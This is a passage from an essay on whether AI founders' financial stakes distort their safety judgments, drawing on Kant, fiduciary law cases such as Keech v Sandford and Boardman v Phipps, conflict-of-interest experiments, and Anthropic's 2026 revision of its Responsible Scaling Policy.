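A founder might instead say that he needs his shares to keep control of the company and so keep it safe. But voting rights can be separated from financial ownership, as they already are at Anthropic, so he could in principle keep his votes with a much smaller financial stake.

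The founder might instead say that he earned the money, or that it is his because investors paid for the shares willingly. Cohen's criticism does not apply to this reply, because he attacks the incentive argument only when it is made without claims about desert or property rights. The founder may be right, but the claim that people owe him his fortune gives the public no reason to think they are safer with him in charge.

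### Profit and the purpose of a firm

The economic theory that Kolodny uses to justify bosses gives a different reason for caution about profit. In this theory, a boss can fill gaps in contracts, monitor people whose individual contributions to a team's work are hard to measure, and settle disputes between people who have invested in skills or equipment worth much less outside the firm. These are reasons to give someone discretion, but they do not require that person to own any of the company.

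*Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* holds that a boss may pursue the firm's efficiency only so far as this serves the public interest. Kolodny does not discuss profit separately, but on this view it can be at most a guide to whether a firm is doing its job. A firm's profits rise when it makes the same thing with less waste, but also when it gets someone else to bear its costs.

Profit is a poor guide to safety because a developer that cuts a month of testing saves money immediately, while the harm from an accident could fall mostly on people who have never dealt with the developer. High revenue is decent evidence that customers find a model useful, but it is little help in judging the risk to everyone else.

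Competition makes it harder to say who is to blame. Kolodny notes that a boss may have to choose between ordering unsafe work and going out of business, in which case workers do better to complain to whoever can impose safety standards on all firms. A developer could say the same about the salaries it pays or how quickly it releases models. If so, the company needs those salaries and that speed when it acts alone, but a government that regulated all its rivals might make them unnecessary.

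### A worked example of surplus gain

Suppose a project is certain to succeed and will cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people from 3% to 2%. It needs $10 billion from investors, who will take part only if they get back $15 billion. The founders receive $20 billion but would have done the work equally well for $200 million. Each group's surplus gain is what it receives minus the least it would have accepted for the same contribution.

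| | Receives | Would have been enough | Surplus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $15 billion | $15 billion | $0 |
| Founders | $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $19.8 billion |
| Total | $35 billion | $15.2 billion | $19.8 billion |

The surplus is 99% of what the founders receive and about 57% of the total.

The project can still be an excellent deal for the public. A cut of one percentage point saves 100,000 lives on average. After returning the investors' original $10 billion, the project pays out $25 billion, or $250,000 for each life saved. Without the founders' $19.8 billion surplus, it would pay out $5.2 billion, or $52,000 for each life. The project saves the same number of lives either way, so safety justifies paying out $15.2 billion, including the original $10 billion, but not the founders' surplus.

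The surplus does not show that the project should be abandoned or that somebody else should run it. If the only choice were between this project at $35 billion and no project, the public should choose the project. The surplus also does not show that the founders are insincere, since they may never have asked for the money.

The result changes if success is uncertain. Suppose the project had a 1% chance of succeeding, the founders would get nothing if it failed, and they needed an average gain of at least $200 million to start. They would then have needed the prospect of $20 billion if it succeeded, and the surplus would be zero. With a 10% chance, $2 billion would have been enough, and the surplus would be $18 billion. Looking only at founders who succeeded can therefore make their surplus seem larger than it was, because it leaves out those who failed.

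It also matters why a given sum is the least the founders would accept. In the example of the project that is certain to succeed, the founders might be able to do the work comfortably for $200 million but refuse to start for less than $20 billion. In Cohen's lax sense, they need all $20 billion and there is no surplus, so founders could eliminate any surplus by demanding more. In the strict sense, the surplus is still $19.8 billion, minus any reasonable allowance for their own interests beyond the $200 million. The strict figure is fairer for founders who say they are doing the work for everyone's safety, but the developer can use the lax figure for investors who have never said so.

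## Mixed motives in ethics and in the law of trustees

Two founders can receive the same surplus gain but have different reasons for being careful. One would have been just as careful without the gain, while the other is careful because of it. If both make the same safe decisions, it is not obvious why the difference should matter to anyone else.

Suppose a developer's chief executive is about to release a model when her testers find that it gives real help to people who want to make a dangerous virus. She rightly postpones the release for three months so that her staff can fix the problem. Investors see the delay as a sign of good management, her own shares gain $400 million, and newspapers praise her restraint. She was worried about the virus, but she had also foreseen the money and the praise.

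### Sufficient motives, necessary motives and accompaniments

Her motives were mixed because she had an impersonal reason to delay (everyone's safety) and a personal one (her own gain). A motive is sufficient if it would have led her to delay by itself, and necessary if she would not have delayed without it. It is a mere accompaniment if it is neither, as when the money pleased her but did not affect what she did.

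| Would she have delayed for safety alone? | Would she have delayed for gain alone? | What moved her |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Safety was sufficient and necessary, and gain only accompanied it |
| Yes | Yes | Each motive was sufficient and neither was necessary |
| No | No | Each motive was necessary and neither was sufficient |
| No | Yes | Gain was sufficient and necessary, and safety only accompanied it |

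In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. Kant supposes that the shopkeeper does this only because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant denies that his action has moral worth, the special credit due to someone who does the right thing because it is right.

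Kant does not say what to think of a shopkeeper who is moved by both duty and profit, and would have been honest for either. Philosophers call such an action overdetermined. Richard Henson suggested in 1979 that it can still have moral worth, provided that duty alone would have been enough. Barbara Herman, in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), replied that this test may give credit for luck. The shopkeeper's sense of duty might be enough only as long as honesty costs him no money, and he might cheat if it did. But it would be too demanding to give credit only to people whose sense of duty could overcome any temptation. Herman looks instead at the reason on which the person acts. Someone can want a profit, and know that an honest act will bring one, without treating the profit as a reason for the act.

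Herman also gives duty a more modest role, as a limit on what people do for other reasons. A shopkeeper may open his shop to make a living and still be unwilling to cheat. This is a more realistic standard for a developer than purity of motive. A chief executive may build and sell models partly to get rich, as long as she would give up the money rather than release a model she thought was unsafe.

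### Whether motives affect what is permissible

A person can lack moral worth in Kant's sense without doing anything wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that motives and intentions affect what we should think of a person, but not whether the act is permissible. In *Physician-Assisted Suicide: Two Moral Arguments* (1999), she considers a dying patient who needs a dose of painkiller so large that it will kill him. Some people think a doctor may give the drug to relieve pain but not to cause death. Thomson thinks this cannot be right, since it would mean that if the only available doctor intended to cause death, the patient would have to go on suffering because of that intention.

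T. M. Scanlon defends a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that someone deciding whether she may do something should look at the reasons for and against doing it. The chief executive should ask how dangerous the model is and what would be lost by delaying it. Examining her own motives would not help her answer these questions. Scanlon thinks her motives do affect what her act means to other people, and so whether they should blame her. Her motives also help others predict what she will do next. He allows that motives sometimes bear on what someone may do, such as when people are entitled to expect her to act for certain reasons.

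On this view, the delay was permissible whatever her motive, and the public has no grounds to complain about it. But if people learn that she did it only for the money, they should trust her less the next time, when the market may reward speed.

Kolodny's theory gives more weight to motives because it concerns offices, and people who hold offices have a duty to exclude improper reasons. The theory does not require everyone to have good reasons for everything. *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* points out that a driver who picks up one hitchhiker does not have to pick up the next. But if a boss gives two hours of overtime to one worker and none to another who is just as suitable, the second worker has a complaint, even though neither would have had one if the boss had offered no overtime. Kolodny explains this by the requirement of Least Discretion. Once the boss has made a judgment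 about one worker, nothing is lost by applying it to another in the same position, so the boss does not need the freedom to decide differently.

Kolodny's example is about fairness between workers, but a similar comparison can help outsiders assess a developer's motives. If a company delays one model because of a risk when investors welcome the delay, it should also delay the next model with the same risk when investors oppose the delay. If it doesn't, and cannot point to a relevant difference, concern for safety was probably not enough to make it delay.

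The chief executive's delay served the public, so she did not breach a duty to decide well. Whether she used her office for an improper reason depends on her motives. If she gained from the delay but the gain did not motivate her, she did not. If the public's interest and her own gain would each have been enough to motivate her, she probably did, because her decisions then respond to her own fortune, which her office does not require. Thomson could reply that the fault lies in how she decides, and that she should still delay the model. Kolodny can accept this, because he needs to claim only that the public is entitled to better motives from someone with so much power over them, not that a chief executive with bad motives should release a dangerous model.

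People in office may consider some things besides the public good. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel 1988) discusses the political theorist Dennis Thompson's defense of legislators who trade votes and protect their own power, provided that they can still judge important bills on their merits. A legislator who never did these things might get nothing passed. By the same reasoning, a chief executive may consider whether a delay will scare off investors whose money pays for safety work, but not how it will affect her own wealth. These considerations are hard to separate because both the investment and her wealth depend on the company's share price.

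### The no-profit and no-conflict rules

English judges have dealt with a version of this problem for three centuries. A trustee legally owns property but has to manage it for someone else, the beneficiary. Trustees are the standard example of fiduciaries, people who owe a duty of loyalty to someone whose affairs they manage, and company directors are fiduciaries too. Under the no-conflict rule, fiduciaries must not put themselves in a position where their own interests conflict, or might conflict, with their duty. They must also hand over any profit they make from their position, unless they had permission to make it, which is known as the no-profit rule.

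In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. Lord Chancellor King ordered him to give the child the lease and the profits. King admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person in the world who could not take the lease. But he feared that if trustees could keep leases that landlords refused to renew for beneficiaries, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

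*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) is harder to accept. A family trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in a private company. While representing the trust, its solicitor, Tom Boardman, and a member of the family learned about the company and worked out how to reorganise it at a profit. The plan needed more shares, which the trust declined to buy, so the two men bought them with their own money. The plan worked, and the trust made money along with every other shareholder. The House of Lords, by three votes to two, still made the men hand over the profit on their own shares, though it allowed Boardman generous pay for his work.

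The trust would have been worse off if Boardman had done nothing. The legal historian John Langbein therefore thinks the decision created an unjust enrichment instead of preventing one. In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005), he complains that under the decision, trustees should not make money for their beneficiaries if they might also make some for themselves.

The UK Supreme Court recently confirmed the no-profit rule in a case with less sympathetic defendants. Three professionals were supposed to win a valuable business opportunity for their companies but took it for themselves. The court upheld an order that they hand over $134 million, according to Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025). They had argued that they should not have to give up profits they could have made without breaking any duty. Mondaq's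 *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits* reports that all seven justices refused to change the law, though three disagreed with the reasoning. A court can still let a fiduciary keep part of the profit as a reward for hard work, skill and risk. Wilde's *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule* questions at least part of the court's approach and outcome.

In cases like these, judges take away a trustee's profit even if he was honest, so they do not have to decide whether his motive was sufficient, necessary or merely present. Trustees who know in advance that they cannot keep a profit have much less reason to let the prospect of one influence them. The rule therefore partly serves the purpose of Kolodny's duty to exclude improper reasons, without requiring anyone to prove what the reasons were. It works best for money, because a court cannot order a trustee to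 hand over his reputation.

Motives may still matter to whether a trustee is loyal. Galoob and Leib, in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, argue that loyalty depends partly on how a person deliberates and how that deliberation connects with her actions. They add that she is not loyal if her commitment proves too weak. This resembles Herman's worry about the shopkeeper who is honest only while honesty requires little sacrifice. Their argument also suggests that a trustee who has handed over every penny might still have been disloyal.

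### Langbein and Leslie on mixed motives

American law has traditionally required trustees to act solely in the beneficiary's interest. If a trustee buys property from the trust, for instance, the beneficiary can cancel the sale even if the price was fair. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule, because a court that finds a conflict of interest does not ask whether the deal did harm.

Langbein would require trustees to act in the beneficiary's best interest rather than solely in the beneficiary's interest. A court would still presume that a deal involving a conflict was improper, but the trustee could defend it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. A trustee who met this standard could keep the profit.

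Langbein's main argument is that conflicts of interest are everywhere and often do no harm. A dentist who tells a patient that she needs a $1,000 gold crown will profit from supplying it. The law could require her to get the crown from a different dentist, but the trouble and expense would outweigh the benefit, so it punishes dentists who cheat and lets the rest both diagnose and treat. His more alarming example is a model American law that lets a husband or wife decide whether to end an unconscious patient's life support, even though the spouse often stands to inherit. As safeguards, patients can choose someone else in advance, relatives can go to court, and doctors can refuse instructions that violate accepted standards of care.

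A complete ban can also discourage trustees from helping. In a New York case, *In re Kilmer's Will*, the executors of an estate had a good offer for some land, but one of them, Ely, thought a chain of shops might pay more. The others agreed to wait only if Ely promised to buy the land himself at the price already offered if both the original bidder and the chain dropped out. Both did, and Ely had to buy it. Years later some of the heirs persuaded a court to cancel the sale, although the judge had no doubt that Ely had acted honestly and paid a fair price.

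Langbein thinks the strict rule made more sense when judges settled on it around the start of the nineteenth century. The English court that supervised trusts relied on written answers to questions prepared in advance, and nobody could cross-examine a witness at trial. Judges feared they would never discover a cunning trustee's fraud, so they banned the situations in which it might occur. Langbein calls the result "*Bleak House* law", after Dickens's novel about a long-running case in that court. Modern courts can question witnesses and demand documents, and trustees must keep records and tell beneficiaries much more than they once did.

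Melanie Leslie, another scholar of trust law, defended the no further inquiry rule in a reply to Langbein in the William & Mary Law Review (2005). She argues that the rule should be strict because beneficiaries are in a weak position. Some are children, and many know little about finance, so they are unlikely to notice when a trustee takes advantage of them. Unlike shareholders who distrust a company's directors, beneficiaries usually cannot sell and leave, and a trust has no share price whose fall would alert others. Leslie also values a rule that everyone understands, because she thinks that letting trustees defend each deal on its merits would weaken the expectation of loyalty even for people whose own trustees had done nothing wrong. She accepts exceptions when people who know all the facts agree to a particular deal in advance.

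In later work, Leslie distinguished professional trustees from amateurs, such as a relative who looks after a family's money. Boxx (2006), in *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries*, explains that Leslie would keep the strict rule for professionals but let amateurs defend themselves by showing good faith, since the rule cannot deter people who have never heard of it, as most amateurs haven't. Boxx agrees that the two groups differ but doubts that amateurs are easier to watch, because relatives who resent each other may hide things. She also thinks that having to prove a deal was proper would frighten a cautious professional trustee almost as much as a ban. She suggests that making professional trustees easier to replace would also protect beneficiaries.

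American lawmakers have adopted Langbein's standard in a related area of law. JD Supra's *Sole interest or best interest* quotes a model law for people who manage someone else's affairs under a power of attorney. Under that law, a person who acts with care, competence and diligence in the other person's best interest is not liable merely because she also benefits.

### Applying the rules to the delayed model

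Suppose the law treated the public as the chief executive's beneficiary. Under the strict rule, she would have been right to delay the model but would have to give the public the $400 million. She would owe it even if she had thought only about the virus, and even if she could show that the price would have risen just as much had she found some innocent way to please investors. She might receive something for her work, but she could not keep the whole gain.

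Langbein would let the chief executive keep the money if she could prove that the delay was prudent and in the public's best interest. She would need the test results, a record of how the company reached its decision, and evidence that she had disclosed what she stood to gain. Even a chief executive who cared mainly about money could probably meet this standard, since it concerns whether the delay was a good decision. Leslie's arguments favour the strict rule, because the chief executive is a professional who knows far more about her models than the public does, and the public cannot escape the risk by selling shares or changing its supplier.

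One of Langbein's main reasons for relaxing the rule is weaker for AI than for trusts. A court can compare the price of land with prices nearby, but it has no similar way to check whether three months of extra work prevented a catastrophe, and much of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests. A judge looking at frontier AI today might be in a somewhat similar position to the judges who first imposed the ban. Langbein accepts a ban where the temptation is very bad and very hard to detect, as when athletes bet on their own games.

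But his worry about discouraging good behaviour is stronger here. Suppose the chief executive would gain $400 million by delaying the model and $300 million by releasing it immediately. If the law took only the gain from the delay, she would be $300 million better off releasing a dangerous model. To avoid this, a strict rule would have to take both gains. This would remove her financial reason to release the model, but also her reward for caution, which the public might want to keep.

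Lawyers sometimes treat a fiduciary's own stake as a protection. Boxx notes that they tend to demand less loyalty from someone with a large share in the enterprise, such as a partner, because she will look after the others' interests when she looks after her own. A founder's shares protect other shareholders in this way, but they protect the public only when greater safety raises the share price, as it does in this example. In a race to release the next model, greater safety could easily lower the price.

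### Why the holders are not trustees for the public

In reality, the chief executive can keep the $400 million. Her duty of loyalty is to the company, and its shareholders have also benefited from the delay. Company law also allows more conflicts of interest than trust law does. Langbein explains that American judges once applied the trustees' strict rule to directors but later chose to regulate conflicts instead. A director can usually go ahead with a deal that benefits her if she discloses her interest and other directors or the shareholders approve.

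To be a trustee for the public, she would normally need to hold property that someone had set aside for the public's benefit. The money that investors put into a developer, and the models it builds with that money, belong to the company. Members of the public also have no way to enforce a trustee's duty to them. Langbein notes that only beneficiaries can sue an ordinary trustee, and that commonly only the state's attorney general can sue the trustee of a charitable trust, which has no definite beneficiaries. Turning the company into a public benefit corporation would not make its directors trustees either, though they would have to balance profit with a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, people who would benefit from that purpose cannot sue the directors for neglecting it, but some shareholders can.

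The moral comparison between AI developers and trustees does not depend on who can sue. Boxx quotes Austin Scott, a leading trusts scholar, who held that the more independent authority a fiduciary has, the stricter the duty should be. By that standard, people who decide when to release frontier AI should face a very strict duty, especially because the public cannot dismiss them or escape the consequences.

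Yet power over vulnerable people is not enough to make someone a trustee. Lionel Smith, whom Langbein quotes, points out that a pedestrian on a crossing is extremely vulnerable to motorists, but the law requires motorists only to drive with reasonable care. If developers only sold a dangerous product, the public might be in the pedestrian's position and might be entitled to ask only for strict safety rules. But developers who offer the safety justification claim that they should hold power because the public is safer with them in control, and motorists make no such claim. These developers ask to hold power on the public's behalf, as a trustee does. This gives the public a moral reason to expect a trustee's loyalty from them, even though no court will enforce it.

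## How gain can distort sincere judgments about safety

A chief executive who wants only to serve the public could still release a dangerous model because she has sincerely convinced herself that it is safe. Making her hand over her profits afterwards, as a trustee must, would not help the people the model harmed. A justification that doesn't appeal to personal gain can also be false, so outsiders need to know how far to believe the people who offer it.

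In motivated reasoning, what someone wants to be true influences what she concludes. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting a particular answer. People who want to be accurate think in the ways they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer search their memories and weigh evidence in ways that are likely to produce it. But they can reach that answer only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable case for it. A chief executive could hardly persuade herself that a model was safe while it was visibly helping someone make a virus, but she could do so much more easily if the test results were ambiguous.

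A conflict of interest is a feature of someone's situation. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1993) defines it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. When a developer decides whether to release a model, the primary interest is everyone's safety, and the secondary interests are the money, power and esteem of the people in charge. Dana, in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, uses a later definition, which refers to circumstances that create a substantial risk to professional judgment. A risk can exist without doing any damage, as Angell (2016), a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, points out in *We don’t know whether conflicts of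 interest influence researchers* when discussing doctors who test drugs for companies that pay them. Saying that AI founders have a conflict of interest therefore doesn't accuse them of anything.

### Experiments on bargainers and auditors

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had to agree on a settlement while delay cost them both money. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and the plaintiffs guessed higher than the defendants.

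In one version, with 94 pairs, some students learned their roles before they read the papers and others afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. The facts and the money at stake were the same, so knowing their side seems to have changed how the students read the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this work and concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Asking bargainers to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the bias, and failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The same review describes a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Leigh Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports another bargaining experiment, in which simulated strikes lasted longer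 when the two sides were more biased about what was fair.

An AI founder is like the students who learned their roles before they read the evidence. She was already the founder when she read each of the company's test results.

Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 auditors at a large accounting firm to judge five difficult, hypothetical sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also valued its figures somewhat more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. The auditors had good reason to be careful, since they had recently come from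 Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents then privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth, and earned extra money if they came close to the estimate of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

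In the same experiment, agents' financial incentives had no significant effect on their private valuations. Some agents received a fixed fee, some were paid according to their client's results, and some hoped for future business from the client. Even those who gained nothing by favouring their client did so. The experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six groups, and the sums were a few dollars, so it can't show that a fortune in shares has no effect. But it suggests that a founder who gave up all her shares would keep some of her bias as long as she was the company's advocate. After years of arguing that her company is the careful one, she would remember the arguments for that view more easily than those against it.

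Self-interest can also bias how people judge rules that would restrain them. After hearing doctors object to a hospital's conflict-of-interest policy, Loewenstein and colleagues wondered whether the objections would seem ridiculous if the policy were about a different profession. They found that doctors showed motivated bias when assessing rules meant for doctors, and that financial planners showed a similar but stronger pattern, according to Medical Xpress (2012). A developer's opinion that a proposed safety law is badly designed therefore deserves some of the same caution as its opinion of its own models.

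Medicine also provides evidence about companies that pay for research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. The sponsored studies had favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often, though they did at least as well on standard checks of quality. Part of the gap could be innocent, since companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising. But an AI developer that tests its own models also chooses which tests to run, when to stop and what to publish. An outsider who checks only whether each test was done properly could miss the effect of those choices.

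### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that people can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away. All estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In half of the groups with this conflict, the researchers disclosed it to estimators in large type under the advice.

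The jars of coins were worth $18.16 on average. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, advisers suggested an average of $16.48 when they had no conflict of interest, $20.16 when they had a hidden one, and $24.16 when they had a disclosed one. Advisers exaggerated their own private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by more than $7 when it was disclosed, so worse judgment alone does not explain the higher suggestions. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more after a disclosure, but the difference was not statistically significant and was too small to offset the extra exaggeration. They ended up less accurate, and earned less, than estimators who had not been told of a conflict.

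Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examine two explanations for the coin-jar result. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to mislead. The second explanation rests on a wider literature that has been difficult to replicate. Irene Blanken and colleagues, in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), failed to reproduce one of its best-known findings. This weakens the moral-permission explanation but does not show that the coin-jar result was wrong.

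Results from other experiments differ on how often disclosure backfires. Some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but let advisers build a reputation, and concluded that disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition among AI developers provides less of a check on safety claims, because customers can judge a model's usefulness far better than its risk to everyone else.

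Anyone can look up roughly what Anthropic's founders own. The public can tell from such disclosures that it should discount what the founders say about safety, but not by how much.

### How much to discount an interested speaker

An umbrella seller who says it will rain has an interest in saying so, but may still be right. Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. The seller's interest affects how much anyone can learn about the weather from what the seller says, but it is not evidence about the weather itself.

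Suppose 200 new models are waiting for release, and half of them are safe. A disinterested judge and an interested judge will each call a safe model safe with probability 0.95. The disinterested judge will call an unsafe model safe with probability 0.2, and the interested judge will do so with probability 0.7.

The disinterested judge calls 115 models safe, and 95 of them are, so a model she calls safe has a probability of 95/115, or about 0.83, of being safe. The interested judge calls 165 models safe, and 95 of them are, so the probability is 95/165, or about 0.58. The table also covers the models each judge calls unsafe.

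| Judge | Chance the model is safe if the judge says "safe" | Chance the model is safe if the judge says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Interested | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The interested judge's reassurance raises the probability of safety a little above 0.5. Her warnings are much stronger evidence because she rarely gives them. About five interested judges, each deciding independently, would provide as much reassurance as one disinterested judge. Five developers that use similar tests and face similar commercial pressure would not be independent.

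The figure of 0.7 is invented, and the real one could be much lower. In the auditing experiment, working for the company increased approvals by a factor of 29/21, or about 1.4. If an interest in AI had the same proportional effect on false reassurances, 0.2 would rise only to about 0.28, and a model that an interested judge called safe would have about a 0.77 probability of being safe. The comparison is rough, because nobody knew the right answers to the auditing problems and the auditors had nothing to gain. But the experiments support moderately discounting developers' judgments more than they support ignoring developers altogether. Nobody knows how much larger the discount should be for people with billions of dollars at stake.

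A developer's interest in profit and prestige is a reason to discount its safety claims when the public has to take its word for them. That interest matters much less if the developer publishes a proof, or data that others can reproduce, though it could still lead the developer to leave something out.

The experiments also assigned people to their roles, whereas founders choose theirs. Someone who already believes that a careful company can build frontier AI safely is more likely to start one, so founders may have held this belief before they stood to gain from it. The gain could still make the belief harder to give up. Agreement within the company is also weak evidence that the belief is correct, since people who disagreed may never have applied.

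### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide those safeguards in time. For years its leaders cited this promise as evidence that the company would resist commercial pressure to rush, according to *TIME*, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026.

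Anthropic (2026) said its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors raced ahead, as Futurism reported.

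Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It presented some of the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

Kaplan and the other founders have much to gain from concluding that a pause would be useless. So does Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy. He had earlier disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. Their argument has the respectable form that Kunda says motivated reasoning needs, but so does any good argument, and outsiders can assess much of it for themselves. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative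 view of the change. They came to agree that one company can't solve the problem alone, and that it is better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep.

The timing of Anthropic's decision to give up the promise is poor evidence for or against motivated reasoning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He also says that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a pause or restrictions with much the same effect. So Anthropic gave up the promise when keeping it was about to become difficult. Motivated reasoners would do this, but so would honest planners who discovered a flaw in the plan only when they tried to carry it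 out.

Karnofsky's account of the old policy is better evidence that incentives affected judgment. He writes that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". Williams and Freund explain that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. In the example of the 200 models, the promise could have made a judge with a stake in the outcome more likely to call an unsafe model safe.

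Removing the promise should make it easier for Anthropic to admit danger, but it also means the company has to do less after admitting it. Williams and Freund doubt that a report that called the risk unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway would cause as much alarm as a pause. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers exaggerated more once the listener had received a warning. A company that has published an honest account of a risk might similarly feel freer to take it, though nobody has tested this on an AI developer.

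More practically, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The new policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic promises that the reviewers will have no major conflicts of interest, but it appoints them itself, much as companies appoint their auditors.

Other critics focus on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had replied that the conditions were "very clear". Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.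 In his view, the promise made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic, and those employees are now extremely rich.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revisions, and that its second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky nevertheless accepts that readers could easily take the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, so the two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Even on the kindest reading, Anthropic's leaders misjudged in 2023 what they would be willing to do once keeping the promise required sacrifice, which is a reason to give less weight to the promises that replaced it.

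### Company leaders' forecasts and critics' interests

Leaders of AI companies also have an interest in predicting rapid progress, because it attracts investors, but that interest has not made their forecasts worthless. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the leaders did better than people with nothing to sell. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were usually too optimistic, but only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

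Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, about 2054 was the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was close on most of the benchmarks it covered, including FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The survey's median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

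Todd's results are good evidence that company leaders know things outsiders do not, and that dismissing their forecasts as sales talk was a mistake. They are weaker evidence about safety. Todd scored a period of fast progress, when anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate. Measuring how often leaders wrongly predict fast progress would also require periods in which progress slowed. In the example of the 200 models, Todd's test is like checking how often a judge recognises safe models without checking how often she approves unsafe ones. Benchmarks and sales figures also showed within months who was right about progress, whereas a developer that wrongly believes its safeguards would stop a rare catastrophe may not discover its mistake until the catastrophe happens.

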